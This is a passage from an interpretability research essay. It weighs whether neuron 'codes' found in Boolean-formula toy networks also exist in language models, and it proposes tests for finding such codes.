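Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. A neuron in a language model always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to see which concepts a model represents partway through its layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

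One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This response to two unrelated subjects resembles an OR of two ANDs. Every positive witness in a formula network with one output works this way, because it adds evidence for True whichever clause activates it. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore compatible with a neuron that belongs to the codes of many clauses, as long as those clauses support the same output.

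A neuron can also serve many clauses without serving two at once. In the random-clause recipe, at most six variables are on, so two four-variable clauses with no variables in common can never both be true. In the pairs recipe, two or more pairs are true in about 15 percent of the True examples. How often a neuron serves two true clauses at once therefore depends heavily on input sparsity and is weak evidence of how many codes the neuron belongs to.

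The result is harder to reconcile with codes whose clauses have separate readouts. In the earlier example with 100 neurons, 200 clauses and nine neurons per code, each neuron belongs to 18 codes on average. When it is active, it sends a signal to the readouts of all 18 clauses, even if only one is true. In a language model, such a neuron's output vector would mix 18 unrelated concepts. If the Jacobian lens can detect the weaker concepts in such a mixture, Shone and Dunlap's finding is evidence that such neurons are rare.

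Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons they identified generally represent different concepts related to the fact, whereas all the neurons in a code compute the same function, so this result doesn't show that the model uses a code.

Other researchers question how far these findings extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of its most active neurons a model needs on each token to limit the increase in its loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The rise fits both accounts, since larger models could be detecting more features or using longer codes.

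In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Hänni and colleagues' construction, for example, needs an error-correcting layer after every layer of ANDs. But even if Linsefors is right, neurons could have overlapping codes. The 16-neuron network has them even though it computes only eight clauses.

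All this evidence is indirect. A direct search for codes in a language model would test whether several neurons compute the same combination of features. Measuring how many jobs each neuron has, or how many neurons are active, doesn't answer that question.

### The value of a test bed with an answer key

Adler and colleagues defend Boolean formulas as a "versatile, predictable, and quantifiable laboratory". Researchers can generate unlimited examples, set the exact number of features, and control how the features interact. The group's hypothesis could also have failed, because training might never have found anything like Adler and Shavit's hand-built algorithm.

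Some predictions from toy models have also later held in more realistic networks. Olah and colleagues described interference weights in a toy model in 2025, and a year later Turner and colleagues found them in a model trained on text. Greenspan and colleagues give sparse autoencoders as another example. Researchers proposed a theory of how networks represent features, tested it in a toy setting, and then built sparse autoencoders as a practical tool. Greenspan and colleagues want to take the same steps with methods from statistical physics.

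The history of sparse autoencoders is also a warning, because the tool came into wide use while researchers still disagreed about the theory behind it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, now argues that researchers misread it. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. If Cammarata is right, a toy model demonstrated a plausible cause of polysemantic neurons, but not the actual cause in InceptionV1.

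A more basic objection is that the reading method requires knowing beforehand which formula the network computes. Adler and colleagues did recover formulas from the weights alone, but only formulas made of separate pairs of variables.

This objection is decisive against claims that the method is ready for language models. It is much weaker when researchers use formula networks to check *other* methods, because they need the answer key to do so. Kodama and colleagues used the answer key to show that an unlearning method had suppressed knowledge without removing it. Researchers could test a sparse autoencoder in a similar way, by checking whether the features it finds match the clauses.

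Passing such a test wouldn't show that a method works on real networks. Greenspan and colleagues emphasize that natural data has structure at many scales. Language models track slowly changing properties of a text, such as its topic and speaker, as well as details of grammar, whereas an OR of ANDs has only two levels. A method that fails on formulas is unlikely to work on language models, but one that succeeds may have benefited from the formulas' simplicity.

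Shi and colleagues' survey grades claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in a network's activity to an explanation of the computation. A successful probe supports only a low-level claim, while high-level claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behavior. The same method could support a high-level claim about a formula network but only a low-level one about a language model.

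Some researchers also focus less on complete explanations now. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Evidence that would support transfer

To claim that a language model uses codes, a researcher would first have to find more matching weights than chance would produce. This is harder in larger networks. In a layer with 10,000 neurons and random signs, any two features have positive weights on about 2,500 of the same neurons, and that number typically varies by about 43, so a code of 20 neurons would not stand out from chance.

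If only 2 percent of the weights were clearly positive and the rest close to zero, about four matches would occur by chance, and the same code would stand out. The sign-based method therefore needs weights that are sparse in the feature basis. The virtual weights that Turner and colleagues plotted for one token followed an approximately normal distribution, with no gap between the weights near zero and the rest, so they weren't sparse in this sense.

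The comparison also has to allow for correlated features, since words that occur together can have similar directions even if no neuron computes their AND. If a model has a feature that is active only when two others are, the researcher would compare that pair with pairs that are equally common and occur together equally often, but for which the model has no such feature. For gated neurons, the search would have to include both sets of input weights.

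An excess of matching weights would still not show that the model uses them. If it does, silencing the neurons in the supposed code should impair the model's response to the two features together but leave its responses to each one alone mostly intact. Silencing the same number of equally active neurons outside the code should impair the joint response less. As in the test suggested for runs of four, the researcher could also use the overlaps between codes to predict which other combinations would be impaired. If those predictions held for features that were not used to develop the method, they would be strong evidence that the codes exist outside the toy networks.
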